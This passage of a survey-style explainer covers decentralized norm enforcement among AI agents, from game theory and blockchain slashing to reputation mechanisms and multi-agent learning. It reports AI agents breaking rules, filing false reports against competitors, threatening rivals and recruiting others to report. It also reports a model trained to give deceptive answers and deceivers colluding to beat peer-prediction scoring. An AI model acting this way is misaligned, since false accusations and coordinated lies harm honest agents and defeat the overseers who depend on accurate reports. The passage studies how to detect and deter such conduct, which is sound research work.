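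When enforcers can punish effectively enough, the best arrangement is for them to punish a violator once, as hard as they are willing to, while everyone else goes on cooperating. If the producers also withdrew cooperation, the violator would be hurt more, but the enforcer would have less reason to punish. Suppose an enforcer gains 10 points a day from cooperation and values each day at 90% of the day before. Future cooperation is then worth 90 points to it, so it will give up as many as 90 points to punish a violator. If each violation also stopped cooperation for three days, the remaining cooperation would be worth about 66 points, and the enforcer would give up no more than that. In Wolitzky's summary of a simple version with perfect information, punishment by the enforcer alone is best if each additional point the enforcer gives up always takes at least one point from the violator.

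When enforcers are less effective, the best arrangement combines their punishments with some from the community, such as temporarily shunning the violator or requiring extra contributions from it.

Specialists also make accidental breakdowns rarer. If producers and enforcers each make a mistake 1% of the time, a producer's mistake can set off contagion once in 100 opportunities when there are no enforcers. With an enforcer, cooperation collapses only if the producer makes a mistake and the enforcer then fails to punish it, which happens once in 10,000 opportunities.

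Acemoglu and Wolitzky first assume that everyone sees everything. When each agent sees only its own past matches, enforcers still do better than contagion alone if they can punish effectively enough or agents are patient enough. The single punishment remains the best arrangement if agents can see what happened in their partners' latest matches, punishment is effective enough, and gaps in what agents know can't be used to make enforcers punish harder. That last condition holds, for example, when enforcers know more than producers, perhaps because producers report to them.

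## Reports that cannot be checked

Gossip, ratings and specialist enforcers all depend on what agents tell one another. Unlike the agents in Ali and Miller's model, real agents can also make things up. In the data service, a sixth company can't tell whether agent 1's accusation against agent 5 is true or invented to get rid of a competitor.

How much the sixth company has to take on trust depends on what it receives:

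| Kind of evidence | Example | What the sixth company has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A report | Agent 1 says that agent 5 broke the limit. | Agent 1 is honest and read its log correctly. |
| Corroborated reports | Agents 1, 2 and 3 all say so. | At least one of the three is honest and correct. |
| Verifiable evidence | Agent 1 hands over 150 requests that agent 5 signed and dated within one minute. | Only agent 5 can produce its signature. |

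Corroboration protects the innocent only if there are too few liars to supply all the required reports. If at most two of the five agents would lie, then matching accusations from three agents include at least one honest report, but three liars could convict anyone. Agents can rely on verifiable evidence even when a known liar presents it.

### Signed contradictions

The clearest examples of verifiable evidence come from blockchains, which are records of transactions that many computers maintain together. In *proof-of-stake* blockchains such as Ethereum, the computers that propose and vote on new blocks of transactions, called *validators*, must first deposit some of the blockchain's currency. Ethereum's guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences that make a validator lose part of its deposit: proposing two different blocks for the same position in the chain, voting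 for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which would in effect change history. Validators sign their proposals and votes, so two conflicting messages signed by the same validator prove the offence to anyone.

The penalty is automatic. A validator with 32 ether immediately loses 0.0078125 ether and has to leave the network over the next 36 days. On day 18 it loses a further amount, which grows with the number of validators that committed offences around the same time. An isolated offender therefore loses little, but members of a large group can lose their entire deposits. According to the guide, the penalties discourage validators from all running the same software, since one bug could make them all contradict themselves at once. A similar rule would give companies a reason not to build all their agents on one AI model.

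*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines the general property, *accountable safety*, by two conditions. If the record splits into conflicting versions, cryptographic proof must identify at least a given number of violators, and the chance that it identifies an honest validator must be negligible. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025), in *Accountable Liveness*, note that well-designed systems can meet these conditions even if all but two participants are dishonest. The two honest participants compare the messages they received and see who signed both versions.

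However, proof of guilt doesn't guarantee punishment. *Bitcoin Staking* (2024) points out that a validator can withdraw its deposit before contradicting itself. If more than a third of the validators are dishonest, they can also keep the evidence off the chain. According to eth2book.info's *Part 2*, someone has to submit the evidence, so the validator whose block includes it earns a reward.

Ethereum relies on a public record as well as on proof of violations. All validators see the evidence in the same block and apply the same penalty, so none has to guess what the others know. Agents without such a record can still pass verifiable evidence to one another, but to shut out a violator together, each must also be confident that the others have received it.

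#### When the offence is silence

A validator that never votes doesn't contradict itself, and its missing votes may have been lost in transit. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that the other validators can convict it only by corroborating one another. In their scheme, validators that see no progress blame those that seem to be delaying it. When the network delivers messages on time, no honest validator blames another, so a dishonest minority can't produce a majority against an honest validator. If the network is on time in more than half of all periods, any validator that a majority blames in more than half of all periods must be guilty.

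This simple test never blames innocent participants but can miss guilty ones, so the full method first discards periods in which the pattern of blame looks unreliable. It still works only if fewer than half of the participants are dishonest and the network is late less than half the time. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that blockchains with the usual security guarantees can't avoid these requirements. If half of the participants were dishonest, each half could accuse the other of silence, and an outsider couldn't tell which half was lying.

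*SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint family of blockchain protocols, stresses that once a third or more of the validators are dishonest, the method doesn't keep the system running and only makes the standstill punishable. An offender may also go silent toward some participants and not others. For such cases, *Vigil* (2026) again treats accusations by more than half of the participants as a certificate that outsiders can accept. In the data service, if agent 5 throttles only agent 1, there is no majority of witnesses to accuse it.

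Ethereum also penalizes validators for not voting, without proof that they are at fault. If the validators go more than four voting periods without final agreement on new blocks, those that fail to vote gradually lose their deposits until the active ones hold more than two-thirds of the total. The penalty is the same whether a validator lost its connection or withheld its votes on purpose.

### Which violations leave proof

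Agent 5 can hide excess traffic by splitting it among the four relays, but designers could make this violation provable. Suppose each request must carry a signed number from 1 to 100, and an agent may use each number only once a minute. To send 200 requests in a minute, agent 5 has to reuse numbers. When the four relays compare logs, they will find two different requests with the same number, which proves the violation. Whether agent 5 broke the limit also becomes a yes-or-no fact, so the agents no longer have to coordinate on uncertain estimates of its traffic.

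Other violations are harder to prove, even if agents sign everything they send:

| Violation | What signed records can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the request limit | The agent used a number twice. | Nothing |
| Promising the same capacity to two customers | The agent signed two conflicting contracts. | Nothing |
| Throttling a partner's requests | The answer came back late. | Whether the relay or the database caused the delay |
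| Posting misleading content | The agent posted these words. | Whether the words mislead |

Observers who all have the complete evidence can still disagree about whether content is misleading. Ye and Steinhardt compared two AI judges that assessed the same agents against the same written rules. The judges agreed on 89% of the agents that wrote advertisements, 81% of those that answered chatbot requests and 82% of those that fished from a shared lake. The cheaper judge missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger one found. The stronger judge's instructions were to accept ordinary hype such as "best on the market" but flag the claim that a charger "works with every device ever made". Many real advertisements fall between these examples.

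### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt, in work from July 2026, tested what happens when AI agents can report one another for violations of this kind. They built three simulated environments:

- In *social media marketing*, 16 to 64 agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users each vote for their favorite post. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
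- In *chatbot competition*, 16 to 64 agents meet in pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies.
- In *fishing*, 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish per round from a lake that starts with 3,000. The stock regrows, but the fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 fish are left. The rules follow a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

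Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Half of the agents were "good" and half were "bad". Some bad agents ran on a model fine-tuned (trained further) on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. Others had prompts that told them to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also hinted that they should abuse the reporting system or directly told them to. An agent could report any other agent with a short written reason. Under the simplest mechanism, one report removed the accused agent.

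The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones, although their instructions included the rules. They also filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot environments, where the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it would report a rival because the rival's product competed directly with its own. A few sent private messages that threatened competitors or asked another agent to report a third.

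With 16 marketing agents and 64 votes, removing one competitor raises the others' average only from 4 votes to about 4.3. But an agent loses nothing by making a false report under this mechanism, so even a small gain makes it worthwhile.

In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. An advertiser gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when agents that take too much are removed. By contrast, agents prompted to win at all costs reported so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds. The main pattern also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. More fine-tuning on the harmful data led to more false reports.

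### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared this simplest mechanism, which they call Naive, with four alternatives. In all four, a small AI model, the *verifier*, reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the stated reason for the report.

| Mechanism | When it removes the accused | What a rejected report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | After any report | Nothing, since no report is rejected |
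| Checked | If the verifier confirms the report | Nothing |
| Backfire | If the verifier confirms the report | Removal |
| RepVote | If reports carry enough weight to trigger a check and the verifier confirms them | A lower reliability score |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | A reduction in the score that grows with each rejected report |

The reliability score in the last two mechanisms estimates how likely an agent's reports are to be valid. If the verifier has confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, the score is

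$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi(f)},$$

where φ(*f*) is the penalty for rejected reports. A new agent has a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the verifier checks the accused once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check.

RepVote counts each rejected report once, so φ(*f*) = *f*. An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones to keep its score high. Counting each rejected report three times makes this harder. EscRepVote makes it harder still by counting the first rejected report three times, the second six times, the third nine times, and so on. The table applies all three rules to an agent with three confirmed and three rejected reports. The last column gives the largest number of false reports that an agent could include among 300 while keeping its score at 2/3 or above.

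| Rule | Penalty | Score | Reports at this score that trigger a check | False reports possible among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (RepVote) | 3 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 | 2 | 100 |
| Triple weight | 9 | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 | 2 | 42 |
| Escalating (EscRepVote) | 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 | 5/24 ≈ 0.21 | 4 | 9 |

Under escalation, any steady rate of rejected reports eventually drives an agent's score to zero, even if the agent is honest. Suppose the verifier rejects one in 20 of an honest agent's reports, because either the agent or the verifier is wrong. After 100 reports the agent's score is 0.68, just above the starting value, but after 200 it is 0.54. The simulations were too short for this to matter much, but a long-running platform would have to let old mistakes expire.

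#### Which mechanism works best

For each round, Ye and Steinhardt recorded the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed so far. They combined these shares into a score, where 1 is equivalent to removing agents at random and higher is better. The table shows each mechanism's scores for the fine-tuned bad agents and for those explicitly instructed to abuse the reporting system, along with its lowest score across all 12 combinations of environment and bad agent.

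| Mechanism | Fine-tuned: marketing | Fine-tuned: chatbot | Fine-tuned: fishing | Told to abuse: marketing | Told to abuse: chatbot | Told to abuse: fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
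| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 | 1.77 |

No mechanism came first in all 12 combinations. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts hinted at abuse or ordered it. Backfire removes such agents because they file many false reports. But it also removes good agents for honest mistakes, and it did worse than chance against fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 combinations, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. It also used less of the verifier's time than Checked did in eight combinations.

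Half of the agents in these tests were bad. If only a few were, a larger share of honest agents' reports would probably be mistakes, as with the detectors for the copying tool, and honest agents would bear more of the penalties for rejected reports.

#### What remains decentralized

In these simulations, the agents only watch for violations and report them. The platform collects the reports, runs the verifier, keeps the scores, removes violators and tells everyone which agents it has removed. No agent has to know what another has seen or intends to do, so the coordination problem behind the four premises never arises. The mechanisms show that a central enforcer can use unreliable informants, but not that agents could enforce norms without a central enforcer.

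The five companies in the data service could try to replace the platform by each running a copy of the verifier and calculating the scores. They would reach the same verdicts if the copies always gave the same output and all five companies processed the same reports in the same order. Agreeing on one order of messages is the task blockchain validators perform, so the companies would again need a shared record. They would also share the verifier's errors. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could attack the verifier directly, but they didn't test such attacks.

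### Paying agents to watch

Reporting takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to others. In early trials of the chatbot environment, agents mostly thought about their own answers and overlooked obvious violations by their opponents. Ye and Steinhardt therefore added a reminder to consider whether the last opponent had broken a rule.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to pay for monitoring without fines or outside money. In its example, agents post content on a website that forbids certain material, such as copyrighted images. Posting costs one token. Agents can check each other's posts before they appear, but earn tokens only when they find a violation. If agents accidentally break the rule in one post out of five, a monitor receives five tokens for each violation it finds, which averages one token per check.

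Agents volunteer to check posts when they are running low on tokens. Those with plenty don't volunteer, and those with none can't post, so the total number of tokens has to stay within limits. The scheme keeps the total constant by taking each monitor's reward from another agent at random and giving each posting fee to another agent. If the population is large and the agents are patient, there is an equilibrium in which volunteers check every post and stop every accidental violation, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody checks.

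Deliberate violations are different. Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium can prevent all of them:

1. If monitors caught every violation, nobody would attempt one.
2. Monitors would then never find anything and never earn a reward, so they would only pretend to check.
3. Without real checks, violations would pay, and agents would commit them.

Such a scheme can at best make violations rare. Suppose a forbidden post that gets through is worth twice as much to its author as a permitted one. If monitors check half of all posts, and the author can't predict which, a forbidden post gets through half the time, so on average it is worth the same as a permitted one. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of attempted violations, say 1%, and sets the reward for catching one at 100 tokens, so that a check still earns one token on average.

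Monitors then keep violations near 1% by changing how often they check. If the violation rate rises to 2%, they check 75% of posts, and authors can expect to lose by posting forbidden ones. If it falls to 0.5%, monitors stop checking until it rises back to about 1%. The designer can set any target above zero, but not zero itself, because monitors need some violations to find. At the target rate, authors are indifferent between obeying and violating the rule, like the players in a belief-free equilibrium.

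Simulations suggest that 1,000 agents are enough to keep the token economy stable. New agents start without tokens, so a violator gains nothing by registering again under a new name. The agents can also run the scheme themselves by announcing all payments publicly and tracking one another's balances. In the basic version, the system stops if two agents disagree about a balance, so one malicious agent could shut it down. Alechina and colleagues suggest that the agents could prevent this by using agreement protocols from distributed computing.

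The scheme assumes that posts are signed and that anyone can confirm a violation in negligible time once a monitor has found it. It could pay agents to look for reused request numbers in the data service, but it wouldn't settle whether an advertisement is misleading.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

When nobody can check a report, a platform can compare it with other reports. The obvious method is to pay agents when their reports agree. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* why this can discourage a witness who had an unusual experience from reporting it.

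To apply their example to the relay market, suppose that half of all relays are good and half are bad. A good relay is fast for 85% of its customers and a bad one for 45%. Agent 1 gets slow service from a relay. The relay is now more likely to be bad, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of fast service. If the platform pays agent 1 for matching the next customer's report, agent 1 should say "fast".

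*Peer prediction* removes this incentive. The platform uses agent 1's report to calculate how likely the next customer is to say "fast" or "slow". It then scores agent 1 by the natural logarithm of the probability it had calculated for that customer's answer. All scores are negative, but the platform can add a constant to turn them into payments.

| Agent 1's report | Predicted chance that the next customer says "fast" | Agent 1's average score after slow service |
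|---|---|---|
| "Slow" (true) | 54% | −0.69 |
| "Fast" (false) | 71% | −0.75 |

Agent 1 therefore does better by telling the truth, even though the next customer will probably disagree with it. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in general. This requires the platform to know the probabilities and each agent to expect the others to be honest. The payments must also exceed whatever an agent could gain by lying, such as a competitor's customers.

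Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that some such assumptions are unavoidable. No payment rule can elicit the truth from everyone unless the designer knows how the participants' information is related or their information takes a suitable form. Paying for agreement doesn't require this knowledge, but it elicits only the answer that follows from what is *common knowledge* among the participants. This works for labelling pictures, which everyone can see, but not for reporting a violation that only one agent has seen.

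#### Agreeing on a false story

The main objection to peer prediction is that agents can also agree to lie. Waggoner and Chen show that almost all mechanisms of this kind have equilibria in which the reports reveal nothing. In the relay example, honest agents score −0.63 on average over fast and slow experiences. If everybody always says "fast", each agent scores −0.34, and no agent can score higher by changing only its own report. Agents therefore score higher by covering up for bad relays than by being honest. Always saying "slow" is also an equilibrium. Each agent then scores −0.77, which is worse than honesty, but agents might accept the lower score to ruin a competitor.

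*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a version that doesn't reward uniform answers. Several language models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing a second model's answer and then after seeing it. The second model's score is the improvement in the prediction. If all models always give the same answer, the expert can predict it without help, so every model scores zero. The paper proves that, when all participants start from the same probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them higher scores.

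Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters and the retraining used no correct answers.

But customers can still earn as much by lying as by telling the truth if they all lie in the same way. If they all agreed to call fast relays slow and slow relays fast, their reports would predict one another just as well as honest ones. Qiu and colleagues give guarantees for the case where a single participant deceives and the others are honest, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

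In their experiments with groups of four models, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed with three. These deceivers were only following prompts to deceive, so agents that planned a common story might do better.

Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations were bad, so peer prediction might have rewarded the false reports. Waggoner and Chen mention that including a player whom the designer trusts can steer participants toward a better equilibrium. In the relay market, the platform could send its own test requests and compare agents' reports with the results, but it would then be a central monitor again.

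## Reinforcement-learning agents and the visibility of sanctions

Sugaya's folk theorem leaves open whether agents would find the strategies it describes. In *reinforcement learning*, agents find strategies by trial and error. Each agent has a *policy*, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. Designers attach rewards to events such as eating an apple, and training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Agents start by acting at random, with no concept of a norm or a punishment. When several agents learn in the same simulated world, the punishments each one carries out become part of the experience the others learn from.

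The designers also choose what each agent observes. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents in training see everything the others do but not their rewards. Each agent estimates how well another is doing by predicting what it would have earned in the other's position. Agents that gave weight to these estimates learned to cooperate in three games. Other experiments hide or reveal conduct, reputations or punishments to test how much agents must see to enforce a norm.

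### Learning to punish before learning to comply

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) puts eight agents at a time in a world full of berries. Berries are worth 4 points each, but a hundred time steps after an agent eats a poisonous pink one, further berries are worth only 1 point to it. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has difficulty learning which one caused the drop. Agents can also fire a beam at one another, which takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the shooter.

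The experiment had three versions. The first had no rules. In the second, pink berries were taboo. When an agent ate one, its color changed in the other agents' view but not in its own. Any agent that then hit it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third version added a taboo on a harmless berry, which the researchers call a "silly rule".

Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With either set of taboos they did, and their groups eventually earned more, even after the losses from punishment. Agents first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally ate fewer taboo berries. The payoffs explain why compliance came last. A harmless taboo berry brings 4 points and a hit takes away 35, so eating one causes an average net loss only when an agent gets hit more than about one time in nine.

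The silly rule sped up this process, and groups that had it earned significantly more than those with the poison taboo alone for part of the middle of training. A second taboo gives agents more violations to practice punishing, and chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever rule it broke. Among 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker and may be due to chance. In a separate test that put single agents in an empty room with a marked player, those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish it.

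This world has few of the obstacles in the four-premise argument. The mark is never wrong, and an agent that punishes alone gains more reward than it loses, so it doesn't need to be confident that others will act. The experimenters also decide what counts as a violation, much as the guild does for Hadfield and Weingast's buyers.

### The classifier norm model

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes worlds with no fixed list of taboos, where nothing is a violation until agents begin to punish it. An agent has an opportunity to sanction whenever another agent is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. A public record lists every opportunity, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, and whether it fired. All agents receive the whole record while they learn.

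Each agent uses the record to train its own *classifier*, a second neural network that predicts from an image of a situation whether the group would punish the agent in view. Each agent then gets an extra reward or penalty that depends on its classifier's prediction. The table gives the values for the two worlds in the experiment.

| What the agent does | Allelopathic Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
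| Fires when its classifier predicts disapproval | +0.2 | +1 |
| Fires when its classifier predicts approval | −0.4 | −2 |
| Holds fire | 0 | 0 |

An apple in Clean Up is worth 1 point, so an agent loses points overall by shooting an innocent rival just to reach an apple first. The reward for justified shots also discourages second-order free-riding, because an agent gains by punishing even if others would have punished the violator anyway. But the designers build this motive in, so the experiment tests whether agents can learn *whom* to punish, not whether selfish agents would bother to punish at all.

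In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in another color. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best with a single color. Half the agents get double rewards from red berries and the other half from green. In this version of *Clean Up*, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one of two kinds of pollution. In both, the agents have to agree on a goal and then get everyone to work for it, even though each has an incentive to eat instead.

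An agent's color shows its recent behavior. It turns red just after planting red berries and gray if it eats without working. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on their face. An agent that missed the act can still recognize the free-rider later. When one agent sanctions another, the first hit freezes the target for 25 time steps, and a second hit within 50 steps deducts 10 points and temporarily removes the target.

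The baseline groups had the same learning agents but no rewards for agreeing with a classifier. Groups with those rewards did better in both worlds, even counting the losses from punishment. In Allelopathic Harvest, their leading color made up more than half of all berries on average. They fired about as often there as the baseline groups, so the gain came from choosing better targets. But a group could get stuck planting blue berries, which nobody preferred, if agents happened to plant them early on and punish those who didn't, because the classifiers learned this pattern.

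#### Limiting what the agents see

Vinitsky and colleagues also ran Clean Up without the public record, so each classifier learned only from sanctions its own agent had observed. The norm was harder to learn this way, but enforcement didn't collapse, and these groups earned more than the baseline but less than groups with the full record. The researchers suggest that the classifiers had too few examples. For comparison, 16 agents in Allelopathic Harvest can produce up to 1,600 examples in 100 time steps, with at most 100 from each agent.

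A more surprising failure occurred when the researchers kept training the classifiers past the set point at which they had stopped in the main experiments. Earnings in Clean Up rose early and then fell quickly. The researchers don't know exactly why, but once agents stop free-riding, the classifiers may get no more examples of it and stop labelling it as punishable. Alechina and colleagues' monitors likewise depended on finding some violations.

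### What a public record of sanctions makes common knowledge

All the agents receive the same record, so it is a public signal of sanctions, but it does not label any act as a violation. An agent about to fire relies on what it sees at that moment and on its own classifier, and it may be the only one that has noticed the free-rider.

The equivalent in the data service would be a shared log that records each refusal and the traffic figures the relay had at the time. From this log, agent 1 could learn that other relays refuse anyone who sends 150 requests a minute. When it later sees such traffic in its own log, it can refuse too, even if no other agent knows about the new breach. The agents can learn the rule because the shared log gives them common knowledge of how the group has treated such conduct, without giving them common knowledge of the new breach.

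*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes another way to reach common knowledge of the rules. Its agents infer norms by watching experienced agents, and the norms persist as agents join and leave the population.

Knowing the rule is enough when one agent can hurt a violator alone, as with the beam. In the two-witness game, agent 1 also has to consider how likely agent 2 is to have an alarm, and how likely it is to act on one. A log of past refusals could make agent 1 almost certain that agent 2 would act on an alarm, but it wouldn't help agent 1 judge whether agent 2 has one. The plan with the copying-tool detectors failed once violations became rare because agent 1 couldn't be confident enough that agent 2 had an alarm.

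A public sanction could also serve as a report of the breach. If agent 2 openly refuses agent 5's requests, agent 1 learns that another witness probably has evidence too. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents can't use the record of sanctions this way, because the record only trains their classifiers. Treating sanctions as reports would also be risky, since agents in these worlds sometimes shoot a rival just to get at its food. Other agents would have to judge whether a sanction was honest, as they would with an accusation.

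### When agents can see who contributed

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, varied the visibility of conduct itself. They had 120 people play in groups of five, using the ordinary version of Clean Up, which has one kind of pollution. They also trained agents for the same game. In the identifiable condition, each player had their own color, and a display showed how much everyone had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike, and people saw only their own contribution.

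Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. Both also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported the same pattern.

The agents' result follows partly from their design. Each agent loses reward for cleaning less than the group average. It also loses reward for cleaning more than the average, but at typical settings this penalty is about a fifteenth as large for the same difference. The agent calculates both penalties from the contribution figures, which the anonymous condition scrambles. The human result is better evidence that visibility matters, because nobody programmed the participants to care about their reputations. Hughes and colleagues also assume common knowledge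 that members ought to clean the river, and mention Vinitsky and colleagues' method as a possible way to drop this assumption.

### Private opinions and gossip

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that learning agents needed extra rewards as well as a reputation system to cooperate. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn for themselves how to rate their neighbors, but the ratings still affect each agent's reward.

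Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed those extra rewards in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Ten agents meet in random pairs and decide whether to help each other. Each agent has its own opinion of every other agent and shares its opinions with its neighbors in a network. The agents learn how to form opinions and how to act on them from what they earn in the game, although training also pulls their opinions toward their neighbors' average. They learned to cooperate without a public record or a ready-made rule for judging one another.

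Song and colleagues then removed each source of information in turn. Without gossip, cooperation fell considerably, because news of an agent's conduct spread only as fast as other agents met that agent. Without direct experience, cooperation never emerged, because the opinions that agents still exchanged were not based on what anyone had done.

How often partners see a reputation also matters. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), an agent sees its partner's reputation only with probability *q*, and otherwise treats the partner as good. Suppose refusing to help saves an agent 3 points, but the next partner withholds help worth 5 points if it sees the resulting bad reputation. The agent then does better by helping only if *q* is above 60%.

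#### How far opinions should travel

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how widely opinions spread among agents that can also punish. In their version of the game Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which stop growing back wherever the agents pick them all. Agents form a bad opinion of anyone they see taking one of the last apples nearby or shooting an agent in good standing. Shooting an agent with a bad reputation carries no penalty. In one condition, agents kept their opinions to themselves. In the others, they averaged their opinions with those of nearby agents or the whole population.

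Agents without reputations collected only about 50 apples each because they picked the fields bare. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 under all three conditions, and they harvested more sustainably when opinions spread further. When agents shared opinions with everyone, the largest share of shots hit agents with bad reputations. But the harvest was also divided less equally, possibly because agents with bad reputations couldn't go anywhere they weren't known. With local gossip, agents kept most of the gains without the added inequality.

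In a second game, a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents in changing groups of five, agents cooperated in about 95% of rounds whether they shared opinions locally or with everyone. Each agent sees four others in every round, so it soon has first-hand experience of most of the population.

The private condition in Harvest was only partly private, because the program still averaged everyone's opinions of each agent. It added this average to the agent's reward and used it to decide whether a shot was justified. Agents with only their own observations would not have this average. Wu and Silva also assume that gossip is truthful, and they name false assessments of competitors as a subject for future work.

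### Policies that use common knowledge

The agents in these experiments never work out what is common knowledge among them, but Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) trained agents that do, in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*. If two agents can see each other, and each knows how far the other can see, then whatever both can see is common knowledge between them. Each can work out what that is from its own observations. If both feed it into the same joint policy, they arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages.

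The method has three levels. A first policy divides the agents into pairs, using only what is common knowledge among all of them. For each pair, a second policy either chooses a joint action based on the pair's common knowledge or leaves each agent to act alone. If they act alone, a third policy chooses each agent's action based on everything that agent has observed.

A small experiment separated common knowledge from individual knowledge. A coin toss decided which of two games a pair of agents would play, and each agent learned the result 75% of the time. The researchers varied only how often the agents learned it from a signal that both knew they shared, rather than from independent observations. Agents that learned independently did equally well however often the signal was shared. Those that acted only on common knowledge did better the more of it they had. A method that combined the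 two approaches almost always beat both, and when all the information was common knowledge, it matched a central controller that saw everything.

Performance declined only gradually when the researchers made the shared signal unreliable, so that the agents might disagree about what was common knowledge. To limit such disagreements, both agents use the same random number when they choose an action. Suppose their slightly different beliefs mean that agent 1 should sanction with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.7. If they drew separate random numbers, one would act alone 38% of the time. If each sanctions whenever a shared number between 0 and 1 is below its own probability, one acts alone only when the number falls between 0.7 and 0.8, or 10% of the time.

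The method also learned faster than three established methods in battles from the video game StarCraft II. But the agents there all shared one goal, trained together, and never punished each other.

In the data service, such a policy could match the sanction to what the agents know. Agents 1 and 2 would cut agent 5 off together when a violation appeared on their shared display. If only agent 1 saw the violation, it would just move its own requests elsewhere. The five companies would have to agree beforehand on the joint policy and the source of random numbers, and each would have to trust the others' agents to follow the plan even when it went against their interests.

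### Sanctions that only two agents see

None of these experiments tests sanctions that only the punisher and the target can see. Vinitsky and colleagues' test without a public record comes closest, but their agents could still learn from sanctions they saw nearby. In the data service, a refusal may be visible only to the relay that refuses and the agent whose requests it drops.

Violators could probably still learn to comply in that case, because they experience their own punishments. Learning what to punish would be harder, because an agent that copies the group's standards could learn them only from sanctions against itself. An agent that had always complied would have no examples of what the group disapproves of, so the most compliant agents might be the worst at enforcement. Agents also couldn't tell who had failed to punish violations, so they couldn't penalize this second-order free-riding.

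The experiments with punishment also leave out sanctions that work only if several agents act at once. One agent's beam always has some effect, so no agent has to estimate whether another will join in. In the classifier experiments, an agent's color accurately shows its recent conduct. A natural next test would make those colors sometimes wrong and require two agents to fire together, which would recreate the problem of the two witnesses with unreliable detectors.

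Making sanctions public doesn't guarantee that agents learn from them, either. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents that joined an unfamiliar community could see every sanction there but learned mainly from the ones they received.

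## What language-model agents do when they can punish

The text that language models learn from is full of fines, boycotts and broken promises, so agents built on these models don't have to discover punishment by trial and error. But the theories of enforcement also assume that agents punish the violator and not someone else, comply more after a punishment, and judge what other agents know and will do. Researchers have tested these assumptions mostly with *public goods games*, in which each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone.

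### Punishing peers in full view

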